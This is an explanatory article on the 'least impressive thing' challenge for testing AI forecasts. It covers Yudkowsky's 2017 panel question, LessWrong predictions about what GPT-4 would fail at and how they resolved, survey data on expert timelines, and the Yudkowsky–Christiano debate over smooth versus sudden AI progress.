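# The "least impressive thing" challenge for testing AI forecasts

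## The 2017 question and what it was meant to test

The "least impressive thing" challenge is for people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) to name the least impressive thing they are confident AI will not do by a given date. In an October 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, described putting this challenge to a panel of AI researchers. Users of LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate takes place, later posed it to one another about GPT-4, a language model (an AI system that learns to predict text). Other researchers made similar demands of Yudkowsky.

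The question came out of an argument about timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability. That level is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. People would have to wait decades to check a claim that AGI is fifty years away. The challenge is a way to get the people who make such claims to also make predictions that can be checked sooner.

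### The panel

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a panel of famous researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. In the question period, Yudkowsky asked them to name "the least impressive accomplishment that you are very confident cannot be done" within two years. After a silence, two people answered, more tentatively than the panel had spoken about the coming decades.

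One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a person knows that "it" is the trophy. Guessing between the two candidates gives 50 percent accuracy. The panellist put recent results at 50 to 60 percent and was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90 percent within two years, whatever techniques people used.

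Yudkowsky does not name the conference, but it was probably the Beneficial AI meeting at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. He mentions that Demis Hassabis of the AI laboratory DeepMind was present. The schedule in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists Yudkowsky as an attendee and Hassabis as one of eight members of a panel on creating human-level AI on the morning of 7 January. Yudkowsky also wrote in October 2017 that the two-year prediction had about a year left, which roughly fits that date. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to the essay, *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* (2017), made the same guess. According to Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), the conference discouraged people from reporting who had said what, which would explain why Yudkowsky's story has so few names. If the guess is right, the deadline fell in early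 January 2019.

### How the two answers turned out

The Winograd answer held, but narrowly. Within months of the panel, Yudkowsky was pointing to a paper with scores of up to 70 percent, submitted no later than 44 days after the conference. Progress was slower on the usual set of 273 schemas: Trinh and Le at Google reported 63.7 percent in mid-2018, and Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported 70.7 percent for the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, a month after the deadline. In July 2019, Sakaguchi and colleagues reported 90.1 percent in *WinoGrande*, using a model they had trained further on a large new collection of similar sentences. The panellist's answer was therefore a very good estimate of where the boundary lay, since it was right at two years but would have been wrong at three.

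The dishwasher answer is harder to score because it came with no resolution criteria, the conditions forecasters set in advance for deciding whether a prediction came true. The panellist did not specify whose kitchen, how many dishes, how many attempts, or whether a person could steer the robot. If the robot had to work alone in an ordinary home, the answer was a very safe prediction. In October 2026, almost eight years after the deadline, a reporter for MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) had a humanoid robot clean an apartment while operators controlled it from a few miles away. The company, Tau, sells the cleaning cheaply in exchange for data, because no existing archive shows a machine how best to grip a cup. Experts told CBS News in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen and take out the trash?* that wider adoption of home robots would take years.

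A single good run in a prepared kitchen would be a much easier test, and companies' demonstrations tend to show more than their products can do. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reports one company's claim that its robot can do tasks including loading washers and chopping vegetables. But progress on handling soft or fragile things is still slow. In *Robots are finally folding towels*, DeGeurin (2026) counts folding a single towel among the trickiest tasks robots have managed so far.

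### Why long timelines should come with short-term answers

Yudkowsky's complaint was about where the panel's confidence came from. A feat cannot be more likely by 2019 than by 2027, since the first two years are part of the ten. A researcher who can rule out some feats even after ten more years of new papers should therefore be able to rule out much less impressive ones after two. Yudkowsky adds that the researcher ought to have those predictions "queued up and ready to go".

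Strictly, being sure that AGI will not arrive within ten years commits someone to only one answer to the two-year question, AGI itself. Expecting them to name something as modest as a task involving dishwashers requires a further premise, that their confidence rests on a picture of the obstacles to AGI and that some of those obstacles should put ordinary feats out of reach for now. Yudkowsky more or less assumes this premise, and most of the serious objections are to it.

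The words "least impressive" discourage safe answers. Without them, the panel could have replied that AI would not cure cancer by 2019, and nobody would have learned anything. Forecasters instead have to name the easiest feat that their view rules out, and people with different views are likely to disagree about such feats.

"Confident" implies a minimum probability that the forecaster must place on "AI will not do this" before the task counts as an answer, but Yudkowsky didn't give a number. Mowshowitz complained that people say "very confident" for anything from 90 percent or less to 99 percent or more. He also complained that Yudkowsky later wrote as if the question had been about what a model of the field "definitely prohibited", which is a much stricter standard.

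The date lets other people check the answer while they still remember who gave it. But "cannot be done" and "will not be done" are different forecasts, because the second is partly about what laboratories will bother to attempt. Yudkowsky joked that with Hassabis in the room, anybody who named something too easy would see DeepMind go and do it. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the fuller write-up of a survey discussed again below, gives one way to define what can be done. The survey told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in under a year, whether or not it would choose to.

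Yudkowsky seems to have asked this kind of question before, about his own work. In a LessWrong exchange apparently from some years earlier, he asked someone who doubted his prospects in AI safety research to name the "least impossible thing" he could do next. The doubter was supposed to allow that he might do anything up to that point and rule out anything past it, so that a surprise would count against the doubter's view. The doubter instead offered measurable tests, such as having independent judges rate the output of MIRI's workshops, and the two ended up arguing over whether academics' ratings were a fair measure.

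### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster ranks four tasks from least to most impressive and estimates the probability that each will still be undone at the deadline as 60, 85, 96 and 99.9 percent. With a threshold of 95 percent, only the last two tasks qualify. The forecaster's answer is the 96 percent task, because it is the less impressive of the two.

A rival who expects faster progress gives the same task only a 60 percent chance of staying undone, and so gives AI a 40 percent chance of success, compared with the forecaster's 4 percent. If AI does the task, that outcome was ten times as probable on the rival's view (40 divided by 4). This likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome supports one view over another. If AI does not do the task, the ratio favours the forecaster, but only by 1.6 to 1 (96 divided by 60). An onlooker who started with no preference would end up 91 percent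 in favour of the rival if AI did the task, and 62 percent in favour of the forecaster if it did not. The forecaster would need about five correct predictions of this kind, on unrelated tasks, to make up for one miss.

If the forecaster had fallen back on the task they were 99.9 percent sure AI would not do by the deadline, and the rival had put that chance at, say, 99 percent, then the deadline passing without AI doing it would have favoured the forecaster by only about 1.01 to 1. This is almost no evidence, which is why the forecaster had to name the "least" impressive thing.

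One miss does not show that a forecaster was careless. Forecasters are perfectly calibrated if their predictions come true as often as their stated confidence implies, so even they are wrong, on average, once in every 25 predictions made with 96 percent confidence. If twenty such forecasters each name an unrelated task with that confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong is 56 percent. Looking for the least impressive task makes a miss more likely, because anyone who scans a long list for the least impressive one above the threshold will tend to pick a task whose difficulty they have overestimated.

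### What the silence was evidence of

Yudkowsky thought the panellists fell silent when they stopped saying what the audience wanted to hear and started trying to consult a model of their field. He gave them credit for realising how little they could rule out. But he concluded that most talk of AGI being near or far away comes from "no models" at all.

Mowshowitz replied four days later, endorsing the essay's main points but calling this reading of the panel "entirely unfair". A panellist with a perfectly detailed model of AI progress could work out the chance that a robot will put away the dishes within two years. But to name the least impressive thing, at an unstated confidence and over a particular period, the same panellist would have to decide what "impressive" means, search through a large number of tasks, allow for DeepMind taking up the challenge, and then decide whether to answer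 at all. Nobody has that answer ready unless they expected the question. One commenter with a doctorate in physics had trouble even holding the question in mind and thought that being put on the spot might have led to panic.

Forecasters also have little to gain by answering. If AI does the task they named, people laugh at them, and if it nearly does, they look lucky. Mowshowitz thought that experts facing a hard question should pause and then answer tentatively.

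Mowshowitz seems to be right on the narrow point. If, for illustration, panellists with a model would have stayed silent eight times in ten and panellists without one nine times in ten, the silence raises the odds that they lacked a model by a factor of about 1.1. The change of tone is somewhat stronger evidence, because the panel had spoken confidently about decades but hesitated about two years. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky on roughly these grounds, arguing that people who tell an influential conference that AGI is far away should give some reasons, even if the question was partly a rhetorical move. Mowshowitz finally granted that "mostly what Eliezer thinks is happening, is happening". On this account, the incentives reward speakers for saying "decades" about AGI and nothing about the next two years, whether or not they have a model.

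Giving people the question in writing, with time to think, would remove much of the difficulty. In the LessWrong comments on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one reader proposed adding the question to surveys of machine learning researchers and following up later. Another pointed out that a LessWrong user had asked AI researchers a similar question in interviews in 2011.

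### Long timelines without short-term answers

The more important objection is that a person can be very unsure about the next two years and still reasonably expect AGI to take a long time. A commenter on Mowshowitz's reply compared this to climate science, where researchers can forecast long-term trends without forecasting the weather.

The best first-hand case comes from the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. A reader whom the others call Sarah, who worked on applications of machine learning, wrote that she thought AI was probably farther away than he did and that she owed a reply. When she read new papers, about half the time she was amazed at what had become possible, and half the time she was amazed that it had not been possible already. She admitted that her numerical timelines contradicted one another.

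She was confident, for three reasons, that strong AI would not arrive in five to ten years using only ideas that researchers had published by 2017. Performance on most benchmarks seemed to her to rise in step with computing power, which made her doubt that better algorithms were contributing much. Systems were very weak at applying what they had learned on one problem to another. She also suspected that intelligence needs something more like concepts or models than the pattern recognition of neural networks.

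That is a kind of prediction, but someone would first have to define what counts as a new idea. It also shows how far the challenge applies. If systems generalise poorly because they lack a crucial concept, there should be some modest task that requires the concept and that AI will keep failing at until someone discovers the concept. Sarah did not name one, and her view doesn't logically require her to, since she may be unable to tell which tasks need the concept and which ones AI can do by a shortcut.

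Another reader in the thread described a view with even less structure: a nearly even spread of probability over the coming century, with 5 percent left for later. This gives AGI a 1.9 percent chance of arriving within two years and a 9.5 percent chance within ten, with a median about 53 years away. Someone who holds this view can coherently be 98 percent sure that AGI won't arrive within two years while having no opinion about dishwashers. But a 9.5 percent chance within ten years is hard to reconcile with a panel agreeing that *of course* AGI is very far off. Yudkowsky's argument applies to people who claim to know more than this view assumes.

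Mowshowitz lists several views that do claim more but still imply little about the next two years. One is that there is a great deal of machine learning progress left to make, and another is that machine learning will master task after task without ever amounting to AGI. On such views, a surprising success mostly shows that the task was easier than people thought. A commenter objected that this can be said of any success, so someone who always says it will never have to change their mind. The objection has some force. Chess did turn out to be easier than general intelligence, but a forecaster who wants to use that explanation should say beforehand which tasks it would not cover, and doing so comes close to answering the challenge.

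### What a survey of the same field found

Yudkowsky had a second piece of evidence that experts' timelines rested on very little. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, with 352 responses from the people contacted, a rate of 21 percent. The combined forecast gave even odds that within 45 years machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Some respondents were instead asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast was 122 years. (Yudkowsky gives the figures as 44 and 121.) Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should come no later than the date for tasks, but the forecasts put it 77 years later.

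Yudkowsky attributed this to people producing an estimate they have no means of making, with a sense of which answer is socially desirable. Question order offers another explanation for part of the gap, without any appeal to social pressure. AI Impacts reports that the occupations group answered questions about particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, before the question about all jobs. A LessWrong reader suggested that people tried to be consistent by placing each harder item later than the one before, and so pushed the last one very far out. For a date twenty years ahead, the median probability was 10 percent when people were asked directly and 0.01 percent when they were asked after the list of jobs. This explanation hardly makes the forecasts look better, since a considered estimate should not change by a factor of a thousand because of the questions before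 it.

The same respondents did fairly well on narrower matters. They also gave dates for 32 specific milestones, which Scott Alexander scored in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Of the milestones he could judge, they had placed six too early and six too late. Only one, AI beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90 percent range, because it still hadn't happened. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right. They were too optimistic about robots, giving even odds on laundry folding by about 2021, so the panellist who chose the dishwasher judged robotics better than the field as a whole. They also guessed that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, in 2051. AI systems have since done so, but in 2023 it was too early to count that guess as wrong.

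So researchers who were incoherent about AGI still had usable expectations about particular tasks, which is evidence against the strongest form of "no models". But this doesn't show that any one of them could have answered the challenge, because the forecasts were group medians, which can be accurate even when most members' forecasts are not.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents, and the results were much worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had already reached when he wrote, all before the new panel's median date. The panel had given eight of them less than a 10 percent chance of being reached so early. Those eight are in effect wrong answers to the challenge at a 90 percent threshold. Even if the panel had been that confident about all 32 milestones, it would have missed one in four, while a well-calibrated panel would miss fewer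 than one in ten. But the misses were far from independent. A single system, ChatGPT, reached five of the nine milestones three months after the survey closed, and AI had reached at least three of the others before the respondents answered.

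## What people said GPT-4 would not do, and what happened

LessWrong users later answered the challenge in writing, with time to think, about a single future model. One user asked *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* in 2021, and another asked *What’s the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won’t be Able to Do* in August 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released that February, was already running GPT-4, according to *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, a review by an employee of the prediction market Manifold. Users' tests of Bing therefore count too.

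Naming a model instead of a date created a new problem, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 would be. One commenter in 2021 called GPT-4 "vaporware" that could do whatever people imagined. Another comment in the thread defined it as a model with "GPT" in its name, released before the end of 2022, with at least ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as GPT-3. GPT-4 came out ten weeks too late to meet that definition, and OpenAI did not publish its size.

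Few people who answered the 2022 thread stated their assumptions, such as the model's size and whether it would handle images as well as text, although they had been asked to. The most careful forecaster limited the answer to a model that OpenAI called GPT-4 or clearly presented as the successor to GPT-3, released within two years and not trained on the specific task in question.

### Eleven answers and their results

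In the table, "undecided" means that nobody seems to have run a suitable test, not that a model would probably fail one.

| GPT-4 will not be able to... | Stated confidence | GPT-4 | Later models, up to 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn an unseen board game as complex as chess as well as an average human beginner | About 90% | Well below a human at little-known games | Very strong at some new games, but no direct test | Held, probably overtaken since |
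| Make only legal and useful moves in Battleship | Over 50% | Broke the rules and lost nearly every game | GPT-5 about as good as an average human | Held, overtaken since |
| Contribute to the core cognitive tasks of AI programming | 95% | Undecided | AI agents have found new algorithms | Undecided for GPT-4, overtaken since |
| Count how often a word occurs in a sentence, beyond single digits | Over 60% | Errors on similar counting tasks | Undecided | Probably held |
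| State today's date | 90%, then 80% | Correct, with the date supplied | The same method works | Failed |
| Reverse short strings of text | 65% | Mostly correct | No longer in question | Failed |
| Answer more than half the questions in a school science textbook | None | Top marks in harder science exams | No longer in question | Failed |
| Read ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) | About 85% | From about 6% to 92%, depending on the pictures | Undecided | Too vague |
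| Multiply five-digit numbers | None | Wrong at first, right with detailed guidance | Undecided | Too vague |
| Reason about code | None | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Keep a hidden answer fixed in Twenty Questions | None | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

Five of these answers came with a stated confidence level and have a reasonably clear result for GPT-4. Three were right and two were wrong. Well-calibrated forecasters would have gotten about 3.6 of the five right on average, so the result is unremarkable, and five answers are far too few to judge anyone's calibration.

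A more serious weakness is that most people were not confident enough in their answers to meet the original challenge. Only the answer about AI programming reached 95 percent confidence, and that task is fairly impressive. One user pointed out the trade-off between choosing an unimpressive task and being confident that GPT-4 would fail at it. This user liked the multiplication answer best because the task really was unimpressive, but thought GPT-4 had about an even chance of managing it.

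### Games, where the forecasters did best

The board-game forecaster wrote "perform as well as" a human rather than "beat" because they thought GPT-4 would probably not even make legal moves. The closest test is *GameBench* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024), which had a November 2023 version of GPT-4 play nine board, card and social games with no published strategy guides that the researchers knew of. On the paper's rating scale, random play scored -0.50, GPT-4 scored -0.89 and humans scored 1.76. Prompting GPT-4 to reason in writing before each move (chain of thought) raised its score to 0.16. GPT-4 fell below random play mostly because it lost every match in one game, and the human score is based on very few matches. The forecast still looks right, since GPT-4 had already learned the rules of these games, which should have helped it.

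Later models are much better at new games, though none of the tests quite matches the forecast. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), Verma, Huang and colleagues had a language model invent games and trained specialised opponents for them. Models including GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, won 7 to 9 percent of games, while models trained to reason at length won 31 to 36 percent. In *DiG-bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 69 of 70 new games when it was given the rules, but only 18 when it had to discover them. The result with the rules is the relevant one, because the board-game forecast allowed GPT-4 to have them.

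Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, compared models with perfect play by generating new card and betting games and solving 27 of them exactly. In those 27 games, 99.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as any available move against a perfect opponent. But the games are much smaller than chess, no humans played them, and the models chose from a menu of legal moves. The menu removes the difficulty the forecaster had in mind. In chess, *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that models up to GPT-5 proposed illegal moves much more often as positions became less familiar, and that extra reasoning did not fix this. Current models would probably beat an average beginner at an unseen board game, but a direct test would be better evidence than any of these results.

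The record is clearer for the Battleship answer. Carvalho, Knap and Pollice (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay*, had models play against an opponent that moved at random. GPT-4 won at most 4 percent of its games at any setting, mainly because it made invalid moves. A little over a year later, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, tested a version in which the player can also ask yes-or-no questions about where the ships are. GPT-5 matched or exceeded the average of 42 human players and rarely asked a question whose answer it could already work out, compared with 14.6 percent of the time for GPT-4o.

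### Answers that failed

The forecaster who gave a 65 percent chance that GPT-4 would fail at reversing strings renewed the prediction five days before the release, specifying strings of about 80 to 100 characters. When other users then tried the task, Bing made two mistakes reversing a sentence about a cat but correctly reversed all three of the forecaster's original examples. Three successes can't establish that a model is consistent, but the forecaster accepted them and called the prediction "a miss".

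The forecaster who gave the school science answer proposed an unusually clear test. They would give GPT-4 the text of a textbook for ten-year-olds without its end-of-chapter questions, then ask it all of those questions and accept the first response that looked like an answer. They predicted that GPT-4 would get no more than half right, and only about 1 percent of the questions that required combining ideas. One sample question asked whether you would weigh the same on the Sun as on Earth, and why. Nobody seems to have run this exact test. But *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* (2023), a blogger's account of trying out the model, cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4 got the highest possible score on the Advanced Placement exams in biology and environmental science, which American students take for university credit. A model that scores this well on those exams would have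 little trouble with the textbook questions.

The answer about AI programming has also held up poorly. Its author gave a 95 percent probability to each of several statements. One was that if GPT-4 suggested ten ways to improve itself, an AI researcher would think all ten very unlikely to work. Another user objected that GPT-4 could surely list ideas that were obvious from the literature but too expensive for anyone to have tried. Only OpenAI could check the part of the prediction about GPT-4's own code, but the question is easier to answer for later models. Shadarevian and colleagues cite 2026 work in which language model agents discovered general game-playing algorithms, and they used such agents themselves to develop parts of their game generator.

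### Why so many answers could not be scored

One user predicted that GPT-4 would be unable to give today's date. This is the clearest case of a forecast that seemed to be about ability but was about access. A language model has no clock, so it can give the date only if somebody supplies it or lets the model look it up. Another user pointed out that Google's LaMDA could already search the web, and that the forecaster was in effect betting that OpenAI would not add an obviously useful feature. The forecaster lowered the estimate to 80 percent. OpenAI then put the date into the text that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and the forecaster conceded. Without that text, even a more intelligent model would have failed. Answers about brushing a person's teeth or making tea in a kitchen have the same flaw, since GPT-4 has no body.

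Tools cause a similar problem. The user who said that GPT-4 would get five-digit multiplication wrong, even with chain of thought, added that the prediction would "obviously be wrong" if GPT-4 could run a computer program. Grand and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model, beat human Battleship players 8 percent of the time on its own and 82 percent of the time when a program calculated probabilities and used them to choose the model's questions and shots. Whether the model is better than people at Battleship therefore depends on whether that program counts as part of it.

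Even without tools, the choice of prompt can decide the result. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded nothing for most shift sizes with a standard prompt, but averaged 32 percent with a chain-of-thought prompt. In the 2022 thread, GPT-4 got 12,345 times 13,579 wrong when a user asked it to work step by step, but right when another user split the job into three detailed prompts. Whether the second attempt counts depends on how much of the work the user did.

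One forecaster predicted with 70 percent confidence that GPT-4 would be unable to say anything insightful about a variant of chess in which pawns can advance up to six squares on their first move. Another user added a few lines to the prompt explaining which kinds of answers were too vague. GPT-3, the older model, then gave an answer that the user thought was one of the forecaster's examples of a good answer.

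When somebody in the 2021 thread mentioned "the right prompt", another user asked how anyone would know that they had found it. One success refutes "GPT-4 cannot do this", but a failure doesn't prove it, because a better prompt might have worked. Forecasters can avoid this problem by fixing the prompt in advance, or at least saying how long people may spend looking for a better one.

Many answers also had no pass mark. The ASCII art forecaster tried GPT-4 after its release and put its success at "very roughly 20%", which was better than expected. Carvalho and colleagues found that GPT-4 could identify simple shapes in a grid of zeros and ones up to 92 percent of the time, but could translate drawings of molecules into chemical notation only about 6 percent of the time. Without a pass mark, any of these rates could be used to judge the prediction. Another user had given four-to-one odds against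 limericks that "reliably" rhyme and scan. This user found one of Bing's limericks lovely, but judged later attempts too uneven and scored the prediction as correct.

The word-counting forecast exempted single-digit numbers, but the people who tested it used a sentence in which "all" appears only five times. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) provides better evidence. It reports that GPT-4 could count correctly when the answer was 30 but went wrong when it was 29, which is much less common in ordinary text. Graders also made mistakes. One user posted a simple game with four pebbles that GPT-4 had failed to solve, and someone later announced that it "solves it fine now", but the new solution was also wrong.

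Two well-explained answers remain unresolved. In 2021 a programmer predicted that GPT-4 would be worse at writing tests for code than the Hypothesis Ghostwriter, an existing automatic tool. The tool is a good benchmark, but there seems to be no published comparison. The Twenty Questions forecaster reasoned that a language model has nowhere to store a secret except the text of the conversation, so it would invent an answer to fit its earlier replies instead of sticking to one it had chosen at the start. Someone could test this by stopping the same game at different points and asking for the answer each time. A model with private notes could write the answer there, but the forecaster had ruled them out.

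### Whether "least impressive" means anything for a language model

The blogger nostalgebraist thought the exercise was frivolous. In *gpt-4 prediction*, written in late 2022, he argued that the order in which language models acquire abilities has little to do with how hard people find the tasks. For example, GPT-3 learned to translate well between many languages at a smaller scale than it needed for fairly simple arithmetic. Some abilities improve smoothly as models grow, while others stay at zero and then appear suddenly. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also determine whether a model seems to have an ability.

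He had been tempted to answer the 2022 thread with reading Morse code, an unimpressive skill that no GPT model had, including the newly released ChatGPT. But he expected some larger model to manage it and had no reason to think GPT-4 would be too small. He concluded that neither a correct nor an incorrect prediction would show anything about him or GPT-4.

This is a strong objection to the word "least". The challenge assumes that a forecaster can rank tasks by impressiveness and find a line above which AI will fail. If AI's failures don't follow that ranking, there is no such line, and the least impressive task a model fails at could be something like Morse code, even if the model can do most office work. A forecaster who found that task would learn very little about harder ones. GPT-4's record partly supports this objection. In tests by Carvalho and colleagues, the older GPT-3.5 did better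 at Battleship than GPT-4, winning up to 10 percent of its games.

But the order is partly predictable. *Embers of Autoregression* gives an example in which GPT-4 correctly decodes a cipher with a shift of 13 but fails with a shift of 12. A person would find them equally hard, but the shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet. Someone who knew that models do worse on rarer versions of a task could have predicted this kind of failure. The Twenty Questions answer also followed from an idea about how the model works, so it would have taught people something whether it was right or wrong, unlike a Morse code answer from somebody with no such idea.

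Nostalgebraist instead predicted that for at least a year GPT-4 would do roughly the same kinds of commercial work as GPT-3, in roughly the same amounts, because nobody knew how to use such models well. He refused to give precise criteria but conceded that if he was right, OpenAI's projection of dramatic revenue growth in 2023 and 2024 could not come true. Revenue did grow as projected, so his prediction was wrong by his own test.

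### The reverse question

On 26 August 2022 another LessWrong user turned the challenge around and asked for the most impressive thing that GPT-4 had about a 5 percent chance of being able to do. The user defined "impressive" as economically useful, as good as a human expert, or extraordinarily creative, and distinguished it from "surprising". For example, the user considered reversing a long text surprising, because models were bad at it, but hardly impressive.

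The answers to the two questions were far apart. If AI acquired abilities in order of impressiveness, the least impressive task with a 95 percent chance of failure would be about as impressive as the most impressive task with a 5 percent chance of success. One person thought GPT-4 might work as a middling professional tutor, able to diagnose a student's misunderstandings in most undergraduate subjects and choose suitable exercises, and on reflection raised the chance from 5 percent to between 10 and 20. A forecaster in the other thread gave GPT-4 a 15 percent chance of reading ASCII art. The gap between the two sets of answers is a rough measure of how poorly a task's difficulty for humans predicts its difficulty for a language model.

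### One commenter's list for 2026 and 2030

Forecasts with dates and pass marks are easier to check. In 2022 a LessWrong commenter who worked with robots predicted that AI would reach none of the seven milestones on which two other users had offered a bet by 2026. The commenter thought only one of them, a billion-dollar training run, seemed likely by 2030. The others included scoring over 80 percent on competition-level programming problems and winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students. The commenter declined to bet money at three-to-one odds.

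The list also contained a much better version of the 2017 panellist's dishwasher task. A robot had to wash the dishes, take them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet, reliably and without breaking any, in less than 120 percent of the time a human would need. The commenter cited the limits of robot hardware and found the speed requirement particularly harsh. Without that requirement, the commenter would have said yes for 2030 if the robot's makers knew the kitchen in advance. Operators were still steering a cleaning robot from miles away in October 2026, so the commenter's doubts about the task look sound. The commenter gave no reason for the IMO prediction, and AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

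## Yudkowsky and Christiano press each other for predictions

An IMO gold medal was also the subject of a bet between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. The bet grew out of the MIRI conversations, a series of discussions that MIRI published in late 2021 and early 2022. They disagree about how AI will improve on the way to AGI, and each kept asking the other for predictions that would show who was right.

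### Smooth trends or sudden jumps

Christiano expects AI to improve along fairly smooth trends. When a technology is worth a lot of money, many people work on it and quickly find the easy improvements, so further progress comes in small steps. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and observers can see it catching up. Christiano thought the world economy would probably double over some four-year period before it doubled in a single year. He put the chance of a one-year doubling coming first at about 30 percent.

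Yudkowsky expects AI progress to jump sharply near the end and to be hard to predict before then. He thinks general intelligence has a central mechanism that starts working only when enough pieces are in place. Until then the economy may look normal, and afterwards AI could surpass people very quickly. His main precedent is human evolution. Humans could not travel faster than cheetahs until they could build vehicles, so an investor who cared only about speed would have backed cheetahs over humans until very late.

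Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued about whether the Wright brothers' first flight was a jump of this kind. Yudkowsky said that earlier machines had not flown, and that studying the travel industry would not have helped anyone predict that this one would. Cotra replied on Christiano's behalf that the first flight had little immediate effect on travel. Christiano expects smooth progress on things that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but hardly anyone was competing over how high a machine could fly. Both views fit the history, which is a large part of why Yudkowsky and Christiano had so much trouble finding something to bet on.

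### What people asked of Yudkowsky

Several people in the conversations and the comments on them made demands like the "least impressive thing" challenge, though nobody seems to have put it to Yudkowsky in those words. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted, in about 2008 to 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any particular predictions and said that, on his model, he shouldn't expect to know such things except in rare flashes. Ngo also asked for "clear-cut things" that a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence could do and GPT-3 could not. Yudkowsky suggested making sense at all and inventing a hand axe, and later added learning to multiply six-digit numbers.

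Those answers were about a model that already existed, and Ngo had less success when he asked about future ones. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine a model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said it could do this by repeating arguments from the internet, without being able to do science. He also did not rule out AI writing papers that reviewers would accept, since three MIT students had already fooled journals with computer-generated nonsense. Ngo said this made it harder to find tests they disagreed on.

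Christiano said he had joined the argument to get Yudkowsky to "make some real predictions, on the record". Another commenter told Yudkowsky to name a sudden change that Christiano didn't expect, define it precisely and propose a bet.

The 2017 challenge was to name things AI would not do. Yudkowsky rules out few feats, so his critics wanted to know which surprising ones he expected AI to achieve.

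### The exchange of 4 November 2021

The day before, Yudkowsky had brought up EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. He thought the reported gain, if real, was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view. By 4 November, an outside estimate suggested that EfficientZero needed about a quarter as much play as an earlier system. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold gains, so he did not find another fourfold gain very surprising. He added that few people had been working on the problem.

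Yudkowsky then asked what would seriously challenge Christiano's view before AI was obviously about to transform the world. Christiano answered "big AI applications achieved by clever insights in domains that aren't crowded", and said the two of them would need to put numbers on "crowded" and "big". For example, he said he would be really surprised if the Atari technique turned out to be crucial for robotics, because much larger and better-funded teams were working on robots.

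This was a useful answer, but nobody could bet on it without the numbers. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he tried to name an event, Christiano said the present world was too unlike the conditions his view was about. Christiano offered to bet on any event Yudkowsky named, preferably in AI, and expected to do better in "practically any category of predictions". Yudkowsky admitted that he found it just as hard to name events for his own side, because he thought "mostly the future is not all that predictable".

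The next day Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software and didn't count against Christiano's view. Three weeks later he told Christiano "you win a Bayes point", meaning a little credit for having given the actual outcome a higher probability. Christiano had argued that he should get some credit every time exciting news turned out to be boring. He was right, and this makes the dispute slow to score. Each uneventful year adds only a little credit for expecting smooth progress, and the larger credit for expecting jumps comes only when one happens.

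### Christiano's forecasts for 2024

Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median forecast was that real-time text translation would be about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing at full speed. He thought voice translation would probably work too, but with more delay and at a higher price. He guessed that Google would have a large lead, that translation would cost about a cent a word, and that ordinary video calls would not include it.

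Christiano was about right on quality. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o translating speech between English and Italian. He did worse on the details, since Google's own video-call service had offered translated captions since 2022 and language models translated for far less than a cent a word. But translation was a poor test of the dispute, because Yudkowsky also expected it to become very good. He thought GPT-3 understood text well enough that somebody should be able to build an excellent translator using the same kind of learning.

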